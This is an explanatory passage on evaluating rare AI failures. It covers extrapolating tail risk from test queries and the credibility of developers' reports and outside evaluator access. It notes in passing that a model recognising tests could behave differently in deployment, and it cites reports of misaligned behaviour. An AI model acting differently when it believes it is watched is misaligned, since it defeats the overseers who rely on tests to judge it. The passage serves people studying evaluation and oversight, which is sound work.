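Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures too rare to occur in a test. They estimated the probability p of a bad reply to each query, rather than recording whether a single reply was bad. A query with p = 0.1% will usually pass a single trial, but its p can still help predict the behavior of riskier queries that the test didn't include.

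They assume that −ln p for the riskiest queries follows a power law, falling by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives these values, with the last two rows extrapolated:

| Riskiest query in | −ln p | Probability of a bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.5 | 8% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.25 | 29% |

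With one reply per query, the test would almost certainly show no failures, even though the forecast implies that at least one bad reply is very likely among 100,000 queries.

Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten riskiest queries in tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, then used it to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, the forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the actual one 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. These experiments used Claude models from 2024.

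The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. It uses the shape of the tail to extrapolate to rare queries, but a model that recognises tests could have a different tail in use. The extrapolation would also miss a trigger if neither it nor any milder version of it appeared in the test.

### Developers' reports on their own models

A developer chooses which tests to run and publish, and can change the model until it passes them. A good result is therefore stronger evidence if the developer set the test and scoring rule beforehand and would have published a bad result too. Using the same tests to guide training also creates the problem of adaptive reuse. Six days after GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI amended its system card to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. It added that observing no failures does not establish reliability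 across settings.

Unfavourable results are easier to believe, because a developer has little reason to invent them. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported slightly more misaligned behaviour than in an earlier model. The 21-fold error in OpenAI's replay study is credible for the same reason. But a developer can report some failures and omit others, so the number reported is a poor estimate of the total.

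Outsiders can rarely repeat the most informative tests, since these use private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried the replay method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but outside researchers could still make rough forecasts for chat products without a developer's data. No one has tested whether public data would work as well for models that carry out long tasks with tools.

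Evaluators with more access often accept limits on what they can publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, access to some internal resources. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes this but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, but it may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions.
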